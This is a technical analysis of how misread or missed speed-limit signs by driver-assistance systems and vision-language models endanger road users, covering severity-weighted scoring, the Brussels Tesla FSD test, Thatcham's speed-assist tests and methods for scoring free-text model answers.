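A reading that is too low usually makes the car drive more slowly than it needs to. This is mostly a nuisance in a town, but on a motorway it can surprise the driver behind, especially if the car slows suddenly.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 120 km/h, 50 metres apart. The front car mistakes an exit lane's 60 km/h limit for its own and slows down, while the driver behind is looking away and doesn't react. If the front car slows at 2 m/s², the cars collide after about 7 seconds, with a speed difference of 51 km/h. If it brakes at 7 m/s² until it reaches 60 km/h, they collide after about 4 seconds, with a speed difference of 60 km/h.

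Belted occupants of two cars have a good chance of avoiding serious injury in such a collision. *TARGET setting for high severity collisions*, a study published on Waymo's website, estimates the speeds at which the risk of serious injury reaches 10%. The threshold is a closing speed of 126 km/h for a rear-end collision between passenger vehicles, 99 km/h for a frontal one and 73 km/h for a near-side impact. For pedestrians it is an impact speed of 34 km/h, and for cyclists and motorcyclists 49 km/h. The motorway misreading is therefore much more dangerous if a motorcycle is following.

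Being hit from behind by a lorry is also worse than being hit by a car. Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) explains that injuries depend mostly on how abruptly a vehicle's speed changes in the crash. When two cars of equal weight collide with a speed difference of 60 km/h, each car's speed changes by about 30 km/h. If a 40-tonne lorry hits a 1.5-tonne car with the same speed difference, the car's speed changes by about 58 km/h.

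Real cases of unexpected slowing suggest that the harm depends heavily on how hard the car brakes. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an investigation by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, into about 695,000 Teslas whose adaptive cruise control could slow the car for no apparent reason. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, and usually overrode the car by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions, though it noted that closing the case did not rule out a defect. When it investigated false emergency braking in Hondas, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’* reports on a Peugeot that braked from motorway speed to a standstill near Lyon. The car behind ran into it, and several people were hurt.

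These sources are evidence about sudden slowing from any cause, and none of them attributes the slowing to a misread sign. The Tesla result also depended partly on drivers who could press the accelerator, and a driverless taxi has nobody to do that.

A manufacturer can reduce the danger by limiting how hard the car brakes for a new speed limit, since no speed-limit sign requires an emergency stop. But this also makes the car slow down more gradually for genuine signs. If the car in the village example first reads the 30 sign from 60 metres away and can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, it passes the sign at about 57 km/h.

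### Missing readings

When the system misses a speed limit sign, it keeps the old limit, so the danger depends on what that limit was, which the picture of the missed sign doesn't show. Missing a 50 sign is harmless if the limit was already 50, but dangerous if it was 100.

A test that counts only wrong numbers leaves out missed signs. In the road-works test by Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, the system never gave a sign the wrong value but missed 18 of 39 signs. To judge how dangerous those misses were, we would need to know the speed limit the car was using when it passed each sign.

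The harm also depends on the distance to the next sign. If that sign is 500 metres away, a car travelling at 80 km/h takes over 22 seconds to reach it and passes every crossing and driveway on the way at the wrong speed.

### Scoring errors by severity

Ordinary accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, propose a score that gives dangerous mistakes more weight. They tested it on three small image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, which choose from a fixed list of 43 German signs. None of them is a VLM, so their error rates are not evidence of how VLMs perform, but the scoring method could be used on VLMs too.

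The method starts with a failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering exercise in which a team lists the ways a system can fail, with the causes and effects of each. Gao and colleagues list eight:

- the system takes one sign for another
- it produces no output
- it responds too late
- the hardware fails
- an attacker breaks into the system
- someone alters the input to deceive the model
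- no image arrives, for example because something blocks the camera
- the signal that activates the system comes late

Such an analysis normally rates each failure by its probability, its severity and the chance of detecting it before it causes harm. Gao and colleagues leave out detection because the system works in real time, and calculate risk as probability times severity. They then deal mainly with wrong signs.

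They give every possible confusion between two signs a severity level. Level 0 means no safety risk, level 1 means minor effects that are unlikely to cause an accident, and level 2 means a possible serious accident. Their example of level 2 is a 30 sign read as 80. These are some of the entries:

| Confusion | Level |
|---|---|
| One speed limit taken for the other (60 and 120) | 2 |
| Either speed limit taken for a Stop sign, or the reverse | 2 |
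| Either speed limit taken for a Danger sign, or the reverse | 1 |
| Either speed limit taken for a Go right sign | 1 |
| A Go right sign taken for either speed limit | 0 |
| Any mix-up among Stop, Danger and Go right | 0 |

Each level then gets a numerical score: 0 for level 0, 1 for level 1 and 10 for level 2. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of all test images that show sign i and that the model reads as sign j, and Sᵢⱼ is the score for that confusion, then

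risk = Σ Pᵢⱼ × Sᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i and j, and

safety score = 1 / (1 + risk).

A model with no level-1 or level-2 errors gets a safety score of 1. EfficientNetB0 made 17 level-2 errors and 27 level-1 errors on 6,315 images. Its risk is (17 × 10 + 27 × 1) / 6,315, or 0.0312, and its safety score is 1 / 1.0312, or about 0.97. Its accuracy was 98.13%, so it got about 118 images wrong. About 74 of those errors were level 0 and didn't affect the score.

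### Combining three models

Gao and colleagues also used the risk figures to combine the three classifiers through weighted soft voting. Each model gives a probability to every possible sign. The system multiplies these by the model's weight, adds them up across models, and picks the sign with the highest total. The weights are inversely proportional to each model's risk on a separate half of the test images. EfficientNetB0 got 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o, which didn't read any of the signs itself, to choose weights from the same error data. It spread them more evenly, at 0.419, 0.375 and 0.206.

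| Weights from | Accuracy | Level-2 errors | Level-1 errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 0.974 |
| Risk figures | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 0.979 |

The version with GPT-4o's weights made more of the errors that matter, with 55 at levels 1 and 2 against the other version's 35. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would still have picked it, because it made fewer errors in total, about 95 against 101.

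The difference in level-2 errors is too small to rely on. When the researchers divided the test images again at random, each version made 14 level-2 errors. The difference in level-1 errors remained, at 45 against 28. Both divisions draw on the same pool of images, so the level-1 result is weaker evidence than a test on new images would give.

Large differences in weight can also defeat the purpose of using three models. In a simpler form of voting, each model puts its whole weight on one sign. EfficientNetB0 has more than half the total weight, so it wins every vote and the other two models can't correct it. On the second division of the images, this weighted vote produced the same accuracy and error counts as EfficientNetB0 alone. Soft voting avoids the problem because EfficientNetB0 spreads its weight over several signs when its confidence in any one of them is low. Whether this kind of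 redundancy works as a safeguard on the road is a separate question that belongs with the run-time checks.

### Who sets the scores

Gao and colleagues chose the scores 0, 1 and 10 so that severe errors would count for more. They did not derive the scores from crash data, and the choice can affect which system looks safer. Another of their variants, a simple vote with GPT-4o's weights, made 15 level-2 and 42 level-1 errors. With a score of 10 for level 2, its errors total 192 points and EfficientNetB0's total 197, so the vote looks slightly safer. With a score of 5, the totals are 117 and 112, and EfficientNetB0 looks safer. The order changes at 7.5, so a developer who set the score after seeing the results could choose which system looks safer.

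Some of the levels are also hard to defend. Reading a Stop sign as a Danger sign, for example, is level 0, although the car may then drive into the junction without stopping. Reading a Go right sign as a 120 limit is also level 0, although it could be one of the worst errors in the table for a car that sets its speed from signs. The levels may make sense if some other part of the car would catch these mistakes, but then the analysis has to name that part.

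The three levels are also coarse. Reading a 30 sign as 50 and reading it as 80 are both level 2 errors in the full matrix, and both carry a 10-point penalty. In the stopping example, the pedestrian's chance of dying is about 5% with the first error and about 80% with the second.

Engineers can take severity from injury data instead. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, do this for a different task, object and lane detection. They use the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's age to estimate the chance that an undetected pedestrian would die. At 46 km/h, their formula gives about 3% for a 40-year-old and 17% for a 75-year-old.

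This removes only some of the arbitrary choices. Gamerdinger and colleagues still had to decide how to convert probabilities into severity scores. They treat the pedestrian as essentially unharmed if the chance of death or serious injury is below 50%, a threshold most pedestrians would consider too high. Their decision to count the worst error in a scene 16 times and the second worst four times is also a judgement.

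Estimates of a tolerable speed vary even when researchers define it the same way, as the speed at which a pedestrian has a 10% risk of serious injury. Monfort and Mueller estimate 24 km/h. Researchers at Autoliv, which makes airbags and seat belts, estimate 25 km/h, and the study on Waymo's site puts it at 34 km/h. A company that bases its severity scores on one of these estimates should say which one, and check whether its conclusions would change if it used another.

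The mix of signs in the test set matters as much as the scores. Suppose 100 of the 6,315 images show a 30 sign, and a model reads half of those as 80 but reads all the remaining signs correctly. Its risk is 50 × 10 / 6,315, or 0.079, and its safety score is 0.927. AlexNet scored 0.913 in the real test, so the method would rank this model above AlexNet even though it dangerously misreads half of the 30 signs. Reporting the risk separately for each true sign would expose the problem.

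### Why one matrix cannot fit every road

In the full matrix, reading a 60 sign as 80 is level 1, an error unlikely to cause an accident. That is reasonable on a dual carriageway with a central barrier and no pedestrians. But suppose someone steps into the road about 28 metres ahead, just enough distance for a car to stop from 60 km/h under the earlier assumptions. A car doing 80 would hit them at about 57 km/h, which is faster than the 46 km/h impact after a 30 sign is read as 50, an error rated level 2. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) puts the risk of death at 19% for an impact at 35 mph (about 56 km/h).

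A road with a 60 limit is safer if fewer people step into it, and that depends on the road. The limit may apply to a bypass with no pavement or to a main road with bus stops on both sides.

The Road Safety Foundation reviewed the research and asked experts what speeds British roads could have if no more than 10% of collisions were to cause death or serious injury. Their answers depend on who uses the road and which collisions are possible:

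| Road | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| Many pedestrians or cyclists, or especially vulnerable ones, such as near schools and hospitals | 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Other roads where pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists mix with cars | 20 mph (32 km/h) |
| Cars mix with heavy lorries, and head-on or side collisions are possible | 20 mph (32 km/h) |
| Only cars can collide head-on or from the side | 30 mph (48 km/h) |
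| Barrier between directions, no crossroads or T-junctions, pedestrians and cyclists fully separated | Higher speeds may be acceptable |

The Road Safety Foundation left out rear-end collisions because the evidence is relatively poor, and what there is points to higher safe speeds. This omission matters for sign reading because a rear-end collision is the main danger when a car reads a speed limit as too low. Gao and colleagues give the same level to reading 60 as 120 and reading 120 as 60. The injury evidence suggests that reading 60 as 120 is usually worse, but reading 120 as 60 could be just as bad if the car brakes hard with a lorry behind it.

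A more flexible approach is to calculate a cost for each type of road. For true limit v, reported limit r and road type k, one could write

C(v, r, k) = Σ fₕ(k) × [Iₕ(r) − Iₕ(v)],

where h runs over the possible hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car approaching head-on. fₕ(k) is how often the hazard arises on that type of road, and Iₕ(r) is the expected injury if the car drives as it would with a perceived limit of r. The stopping formula and the injury curves supply parts of I. For a reading that is too low, the hazards have to include a collision from behind, which becomes more likely as the car slows.

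The frequencies are the hardest part to estimate because nobody has a good count of how often pedestrians step out in front of cars on each kind of road. But a developer who used even rough figures would have to state assumptions that a single matrix leaves implicit. The calculation also accounts for anything else that limits the car's speed, because I depends on the car's actual speed. If a map limits the car to 50, reading a 30 sign as 80 does no more harm than reading it as 50.

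### Free text and refusals

A classifier can only confuse one sign on its list with another, so a matrix of actual signs against predicted signs can cover all its mistakes. A VLM might answer "80", "30, but only for lorries", "somewhere between 30 and 50" or "The sign is too dirty to read", and a matrix can't have a column for every possible answer.

The simplest solution is to score what the car would do with the answer. Testers can run the text through the car's own parser and limit logic and use the resulting perceived speed limit as r. Parser and unit errors then count too, because they change the resulting limit. If a VLA plans a path without stating a limit, testers can score it the same way from the speed of the planned path.

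Refusals and unusable answers need their own column. Gao and colleagues list "no output" among their failures but give it no severity score. When their three classifiers all disagreed, leaving no majority, they used AlexNet's answer, although AlexNet was the least accurate. This keeps the table complete but hides the disagreement, which is a useful sign of doubt.

The right penalty for a refusal depends on what the car does next. Suppose two VLMs each see 1,000 signs showing 30, and each wrong answer adds 10 penalty points. The first answers 80 five times and is otherwise correct, so its total is 50. The second answers 80 once and refuses to answer 40 times. If each refusal adds x points, its total is 10 + 40x, so it is safer only if x is below 1.

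If the car keeps an old limit of 80 after a refusal, x is 10 and the cautious model scores 410, far worse than the other model. If the car switches to a map that correctly lists 30, x is close to 0 and the cautious model is clearly better. The car could also slow down, but on a fast road that brings back the risk of being hit from behind. Testers therefore can't say whether a VLM refuses too often until they know what the car does after a refusal.

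Refusals also show why a risk estimate for sign reading should account for detection. A refusal signals to the software that something is wrong, while a plausible wrong number gives no warning. An engineer could include detection by multiplying each term of the risk sum by 1 − q, where q is the probability that a person or another component catches the error before it does harm. If the model answers 800, q is close to 1 because the number isn't on the parser's list of legal limits. If it answers 80 in a 30 zone, q may be fairly high with an attentive driver at the wheel, and close to 0 in an empty taxi with no second source for the limit.

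## Wrong speed limits recorded on public roads

In July 2026, a Belgian road-safety group had a Tesla drive itself through Brussels streets with a 30 km/h limit. In many of them, the car recognised the 30 sign but then displayed a limit of 50. Other testers have recorded wrong limits in cars from several brands. The internal design of these cars is not public, so the results are evidence about complete cars, not about VLMs. They are still relevant because a carmaker that used a VLM to read signs would have to pass its answers through the same later steps before the car displayed a limit.

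### The Brussels test

Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. FSD can steer, change lanes and control the car's speed in towns and on motorways, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it.

The tests ran from 17:00 on 20 July to 10:00 on 22 July, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* reports that the testers covered about 400 km in one new Model 3, on dry roads. The systematic part included 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit. The testers drove some of them more than once, for a total of 59 passes. They had turned off the two settings that can take the car above the limit.

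FSD exceeded 30 km/h on 16 of the 29 stretches, or 55%. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) gives an average speed of 44 km/h for those 16 stretches, but this is the average of the car's highest speed on each stretch. The car may have been slower for most of each stretch, and the average excludes the other 13 stretches. If the group took each stretch's highest speed from all passes, one fast pass was enough to count the stretch as one with speeding, and the share of passes with speeding could be well below 55%.

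A peak in speed still endangers anyone who steps into the road at that moment. According to the World Health Organization, as cited by Johanna.be, a pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h. The injury studies in the previous section give a slightly smaller increase. If each extra km/h raises the odds of death by 11% to 13%, an extra 14 km/h multiplies them by about 4.3 to 5.5.

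FSD displayed the wrong limit more often than it exceeded the actual one. The display was wrong on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches, or roughly 26 of 29, and on at least ten of those the car still stayed within the limit. Other traffic probably explains only some of these cases. On clearly marked stretches with free-flowing traffic, FSD exceeded the limit 59% of the time, only slightly more than overall, and its average peak speed was close to 46 km/h.

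The testers also tested FSD in 12 residential zones with a limit of 20 km/h. It exceeded the limit in five, with an average peak of about 26 km/h, and displayed too high a limit in two thirds of the 12 zones. On six cycle streets, where the limit is 30 km/h and cars may not overtake cyclists, it never displayed the correct limit. It also tried to overtake cyclists several times, and the driver had to stop some of the attempts.

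The group tested one car with one software version in one region, and deliberately chose streets that matter to pedestrians and cyclists, so the 55% is not an estimate of how often FSD speeds in general. Even if the 29 stretches had been a random sample of Brussels streets with a 30 limit, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 72%. The wrong displays are harder to attribute to chance, since they appeared on nine out of ten stretches.

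### Reading 30 and displaying 50

Tesla's screen can show both the limit on a sign the car has just read and the limit the system treats as valid. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that, in many cases, the testers briefly saw 30 as the sign reading and then, a few seconds later and without a new sign, 50 as the valid limit, and that the car adjusted its speed to 50.

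In those cases the camera had captured the sign and the software had read the digits correctly. The error must have come later, when the system decided whether the sign applied, merged it with other information or held the value. Several faults would look the same on the screen:

- The map may have listed 50 for the street and overruled the camera. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the test, and an earlier Reuters story in Claims Journal explains that FSD uses both cameras and map data.
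- The software may have dropped the limit too early. An ordinary Belgian speed-limit sign applies up to the next junction, but a zone sign applies until another sign ends the zone.
- The software may have fallen back on 50, the usual limit in Belgian towns. Brussels has had a general limit of 30 since 2021.

Tesla's engineers could use the car's logs to tell these causes apart, but the testers could see only the screen and the speed. If the map was at fault, the wrong limits should match the map's entries street by street, and correcting those entries should remove the errors. If the software misunderstood zone signs, the displayed limit should tend to change at the first junction after the sign.

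Unclear signs do not explain the wrong limits in Belgium, because a Citroën C3 with conventional sign recognition read every sign correctly on the same routes and kept showing 30. This does not show that conventional sign readers are better than VLMs, since the Tesla also read many of the signs correctly. But any car that retained what its camera had read could probably have shown the limit of 30.

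A carmaker that tested only its sign reader would have missed this problem. On the stretches where the screen first showed 30, the reader would have passed the test even though the car followed a limit of 50. The same could happen with a VLM that reads every sign correctly. The test therefore has to compare the legal limit with the perceived speed limit at several points after the sign.

Limits that depend on the time of day, such as those in school zones, cause a related problem. Researchers who used FSD for 100 days had to intervene at these limits more than 90% of the time (University of Queensland, 2026). Once, the car slowed to the posted school-zone limit in the evening, when it no longer applied. Tesla's owner's manual page *Intelligent Speed Assist* makes the driver responsible for working out whether such a limit is in effect.

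### What Tesla and the authorities replied

Johanna.be has an interest in the outcome. On 7 September it sent its report to the Dutch vehicle authority RDW and the Flemish transport ministry and asked both to reconsider their approvals of FSD. It published the report on 24 September, shortly before a planned EU vote. However, it released video clips, the settings it used are known, and anyone with the same car and software could repeat the drives. It also reported that FSD was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists.

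Tesla did not respond to Reuters. Earlier in September it had released its own study, which concluded that cars using FSD keep pace with surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively. Both findings could be correct without contradicting Johanna.be, because a car that keeps pace with drivers doing 45 in a 30 zone is also speeding.

Tesla also reports 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD active than in manually driven Teslas, based on more than 100 million km in five European countries. That is far more driving than 400 km, but a collision rate also reflects what the supervising drivers did to prevent crashes, and it can be low even if the displayed limit is often wrong. The comparison with manual driving is also uncertain, because drivers may well choose to use FSD when driving is easier. Tesla separates the data by type of road on its *Article 39* dashboard, but acknowledges there that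 the fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation was.

RDW replied that it would consider the report as part of its monitoring, and that drawing conclusions requires thoroughly evaluating all the relevant information. Xavier Lesenne, the Flemish ministry's spokesperson, called FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time, and said the driver "remains 100% responsible".

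The driver is responsible for the car's speed and pays any fine, but a wrong display makes them less likely to notice the error. Someone who missed the 30 sign sees 50 on the screen, which matches the car's speed. Johanna.be compares this to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50. Tesla's manual warns drivers not to rely on the system to determine the speed limit, but it is hard to supervise a car's speed while ignoring the limit on its screen.

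### Speeding that the driver allows

Until November 2026, Tesla drivers in Europe could set a margin, called Speed Offset, of up to 50% over the recognised limit. A Tesla doing 44 in a 30 zone may therefore have read the limit correctly, since the maximum offset allowed it to go up to 45. Someone measuring only the car's speed could not have told this from a misreading, so it matters that Johanna.be set the margin to zero.

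A second setting, Contextual Max Speed, adapts the car's speed to the surrounding traffic. In June, the Czech transport ministry raised a concern about a function that does this when the system has low confidence in the recognised limit. Matching the speed of other cars may be reasonable on a busy motorway, but in a 30 zone the other cars may be speeding, or there may be no other cars.

Governments had objected to the permitted speeding before Johanna.be ran its test. In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed legal limits. On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved a lower maximum margin of 10%. According to Tesla Mag (2026), the margin also returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin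 Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that Tesla had requested the changes.

The margin is a percentage of whatever limit the system has settled on:

highest permitted speed = perceived speed limit × (1 + margin).

If the perceived limit is wrong, the margin therefore enlarges the error. On a street with a legal limit of 30 km/h, the car could go up to these speeds:

| Perceived speed limit | No margin | 10% margin | 50% margin |
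|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 33 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 55 km/h | 75 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 80 km/h | 88 km/h | 120 km/h |

When the system reads the limit correctly, the cap lowers the car's highest speed from 45 to 33. When it misreads a 30 limit as 50, the car can still reach 50 with no margin added, which is faster than the 45 that the old maximum margin allowed with a correct reading. To fix the problem in Brussels, Tesla would have to correct the limit the system perceives.

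RDW approved further changes on 16 November, according to Playtech.ro's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită*. Drivers now have to confirm a maximum speed above the displayed limit, and the speed-limit sign on the screen pulses red when the car exceeds the limit, as UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* describes. These measures should help against deliberate or careless speeding. But the warning probably uses the displayed limit, in which case a car doing 44 in a 30 zone would not trigger it if the screen showed 50.

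### Speed-limit displays in other cars

Other brands get limits wrong too. In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation that rates cars for insurers, published a comparison of intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in three cars. ISA, which is required in new EU cars, determines the speed limit and warns the driver or limits the speed. Thatcham drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 for more than 4,500 miles over three weeks, according to *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* (Hyde, 2026).

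Thatcham scored the cars in two ways. One was the share of the distance with the correct limit on display, which is how the EU approval test measures accuracy. The other was the share of speed-limit changes that the car got right. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives the results for the worst and best cars:

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change |
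|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The MG was therefore wrong at about one speed limit change in four, although it was correct for just over 90% of the distance, which is the EU's threshold. For example, suppose a 20-mile drive has 18 miles of open road and four half-mile villages. A car that shows the right limit on the open road and the wrong one in every village is correct for 90% of the distance, but it is wrong at four of the eight changes, each on entering a village, where people are most likely to be walking.

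The MG was wrong for 8.7% of the distance but at 25.7% of the speed limit changes, so its errors must have ended before the next change or fallen mostly on short stretches. If every error had lasted until the next change, and all stretches were equally long, the two rates would be the same. Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, so slightly late readings do not explain the difference.

The scores by limit change combine missed signs with misread ones, and limits recorded too high with limits recorded too low. As the previous section showed, some of these errors can be far more dangerous than others. A car that scores 74.3% could make errors that are mostly a nuisance, or it could often speed through villages.

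All three cars displayed speed limits that do not exist in British law, including several instances of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, according to Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, recommends filtering out such values for each country. This would be a simple improvement, and it is surprising that cars on sale lack it, but it would not catch an incorrect reading of 60 mph in a 30 mph zone.

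Thatcham warns that false limits can cause harsh braking or acceleration in a car whose cruise control follows them. Which?'s *‘Dangerous’, ‘annoying’ and ‘absolutely hopeless’* quotes a driver whose car suddenly braked from 110 to 40 km/h on a motorway. The driver believed the car had picked up a sign on a side road. That would be the same kind of mistake as obeying the exit lane's limit, but one driver's account can't establish the cause without the car's logs.

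In November 2026, the British magazine Auto Express compared seven new cars. BMWBlog's *The BMW iX3 Beat Tesla And Volvo* (2026) reports the scores, which combine speed assistance with monitoring of the driver's attention:

| Car | Score out of 21 | Speed-limit errors |
|---|---|---|
| BMW iX3 | 21 | None |
| Volvo EX60 | 20 | One |
| Ford Puma Gen-E | 16 | Missed some signs |
| Volkswagen T-Roc | 15 | Inconsistent readings |
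| Tesla Model Y, without FSD | 12 | Several misreadings |
| Jaecoo 7 | 9 | Different limits on its two displays |
| Leapmotor B10 | 2 | Less accurate than the other cars |

The Russian-language article *Эксперты испытали системы безопасности семи автомобилей на дорогах* gives the route's length as only about 60 km and is also the source for the Leapmotor's accuracy. The BMW's error-free run is encouraging but limited evidence. If the route had 40 changes of limit, for example, a car that gets one change in 20 wrong would still have about a 13% chance of finishing without an error. The total scores are also a poor guide to sign reading because they include other systems, such as the Volkswagen's attention monitoring, which a pair of glasses could fool.

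The Jaecoo's conflicting displays show that a car can hold more than one value for the speed limit. The value on the dashboard may differ from the one cruise control uses, so testers who score the dashboard should also record the car's speed.

### Recalls and crash investigations

Tests like these measure displayed limits and speeds, so they don't establish how often a wrong limit leads to a crash. Official investigations might establish this, but the closest American cases do not.

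In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in the United States that had FSD Beta, an earlier version of its system. Most of the faults listed in NHTSA's recall notice concerned behaviour at junctions, but one was that the system might not respond sufficiently when the posted speed limit changed. The notice does not specify whether the system misread signs, missed them, or read them correctly but slowed down too late. Tesla corrected the faults with a software update and said it knew of no resulting injuries or deaths.

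NHTSA has also been examining crashes involving FSD in poor visibility. Fog or glare can hide a pedestrian or a stopped car as well as a speed-limit sign, so a crash in fog is not by itself evidence of a misread sign. Neither case establishes that a misread speed limit caused a crash.

To establish that, investigators would need the legal limit, the limit the car perceived, taken from its log, and the driver's settings. They would also have to work out whether the crash would have happened at the lower speed. Police reports often include the legal limit, but the officer can't see what limit the software was using before the crash.

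A police record of a speeding stop would not show whether the car had misread the sign, because FSD can exceed a limit it has recognised correctly. For example, a writer for Electrek was pulled over within a couple of minutes of turning on FSD and got a speeding ticket. The writer accepted responsibility and blamed Tesla's removal of a setting that used to prevent this, not a misread sign.

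## Testing what the model reports and whether it used the image

Road tests like the one in Brussels show only the speed limit on the car's screen and the speed of the car. A developer with access to the model can test it much earlier by running it on stored camera images and comparing its answers with what the images show. Because a VLM answers in free text, the developer needs rules for deciding which answers are right.

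A model can answer correctly without using the image. Asked for the speed limit on a town street, it can answer 50 without reading the sign and will often be right, because 50 is the usual limit there. So the developer also has to test visual grounding, the degree to which an answer depends on the image rather than on what is usual or how the question is worded.

### Turning free text into counts

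Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, propose a procedure for testing VLMs before anyone puts them in a car. The researchers, from Gothenburg in Sweden, took 1,000 images from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. All the images came from a front camera in Boston in daytime. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and the open model LLaVA. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the method is now more useful than the scores. It has five steps:

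1. The prompt lists the objects that count: cars, buses, trucks, bicycles, motorcycles, pedestrians, and red, green or yellow traffic lights.
2. Further rules settle unclear cases. Only objects on the road count, so the model should leave out people on the pavement. Traffic lights count wherever they are, if their colour is recognisable.
3. The model must answer with a comma-separated list and nothing else. It writes "car, car" for two cars and leaves the answer empty if it finds no relevant objects.
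4. Two people label the images by the same rules. Each labelled half of the images and then checked the other's half.
5. A program treats synonyms such as "car" and "automobile" as the same word, and compares the two lists without regard to order.

If L is the model's list and G is the human one, the program counts

errors = |L \ G| + |G \ L|,

where the first term is the number of objects only the model listed and the second is the number only the people listed. Dividing by |L ∪ G|, the size of the two lists combined, gives an error rate between 0 and 1. Suppose an image shows two cars and a red light, and the model answers "car, traffic light green". The model has added a green light and left out a car and the red light, which makes three errors. The combined list has four entries, so the error rate is 0.75.

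| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a fully correct list | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Average error rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Objects reported but not there | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Objects overlooked | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

The first row is a strict measure, because a single missing car makes the whole list wrong. The last two rows are more informative. All three models overlooked more objects than they invented, and GPT-4o overlooked almost 14 for each one it invented. GPT-4.5-preview had a lower error rate than GPT-4o but invented 98 more objects. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues call both kinds of error hallucinations, but a developer should distinguish between them, because a car can brake unnecessarily for an invented pedestrian but can kill one the model overlooked.

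Some of the omissions may come from the prompt's rule to leave out anything that wasn't clearly visible, since a model could reasonably judge visibility differently from the annotators. The annotators agreed perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 1, but they did so while checking each other's labels. Two people labeling the same images separately would probably agree less often.

The list of objects did not include road signs. A developer could add "speed limit 30", "speed limit 50" and so on, but the error rate would be of little use. If an image contains only a 30 sign, the error rate is 1 whether the model answers 80, answers 40 or gives no answer.

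Mahawatta Dona and colleagues mention that VLMs sometimes refuse to process an image, but they don't list refusals separately in their results. In their format, an empty answer means that the road is clear, so if the software turns a blocked request into an empty answer, the test will record the refusal as a clear road.

### Scoring longer answers

Some developers want the model to describe the scene or give a reason for slowing down, which it can't do by choosing from a fixed list of answers. They usually score such text by comparing its wording with a reference answer or by having another language model grade it, but neither method is reliable for speed limits.

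ROUGE-L, a common measure of how closely the wording of two texts matches, is based on the longest series of words they share in the same order. If the reference answer is "The speed limit is 30", then "The speed limit is 80" shares four of its five words and scores 0.8. The correct answer "30" scores only 0.33 because the other four words are missing.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 VLMs on driving questions and found the same weakness. When a language model graded the answers on content, the grades varied widely among answers that all scored about 0.2 on ROUGE-L. DriveLM, which had been trained on this type of question, scored far above the other models on ROUGE-L but below GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B in the grades, because its training had mostly taught it the phrasing of the reference answers.

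The grades also had problems. The grader, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave one answer 86 points out of 100 when it had only the scoring rules and the correct answer. The same answer got 65 points when the researchers added the question, and 60 when they also added a description of the object. In another example, two models listed different objects and both got 60 points, including 25 for clarity and grammar. A well-written answer with the wrong speed limit would also get those 25 points.

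Language models grade more reliably when the decision is simple. In *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025) used one to sort answers to risky driving instructions into safe, weakly safe and unsafe, and it agreed with human experts 99.74% of the time. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a grader that sorted short factual answers into correct, incorrect and refused agreed with a person in 98% to 100% of cases. Agreement was only 88.3% on the legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where the grader often accepted general answers that left out a required name.

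Even a grader with 99.74% accuracy may not be accurate enough for sign reading. Suppose a model reads 10,000 signs and gets 20 wrong. The grader would make 26 mistakes, more than the model it is grading. A short program that compares two numbers avoids this problem.

The scoring program needs testing too. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a first run in which a small model seemed to answer every trivia question correctly. The researchers knew this was wrong because they had read some of its incorrect answers. Their program was searching the grader's verdicts for the word "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT". A program that searches for "30" has the same flaw because it also matches "130". Running the program on deliberately wrong answers first would reveal the flaw.

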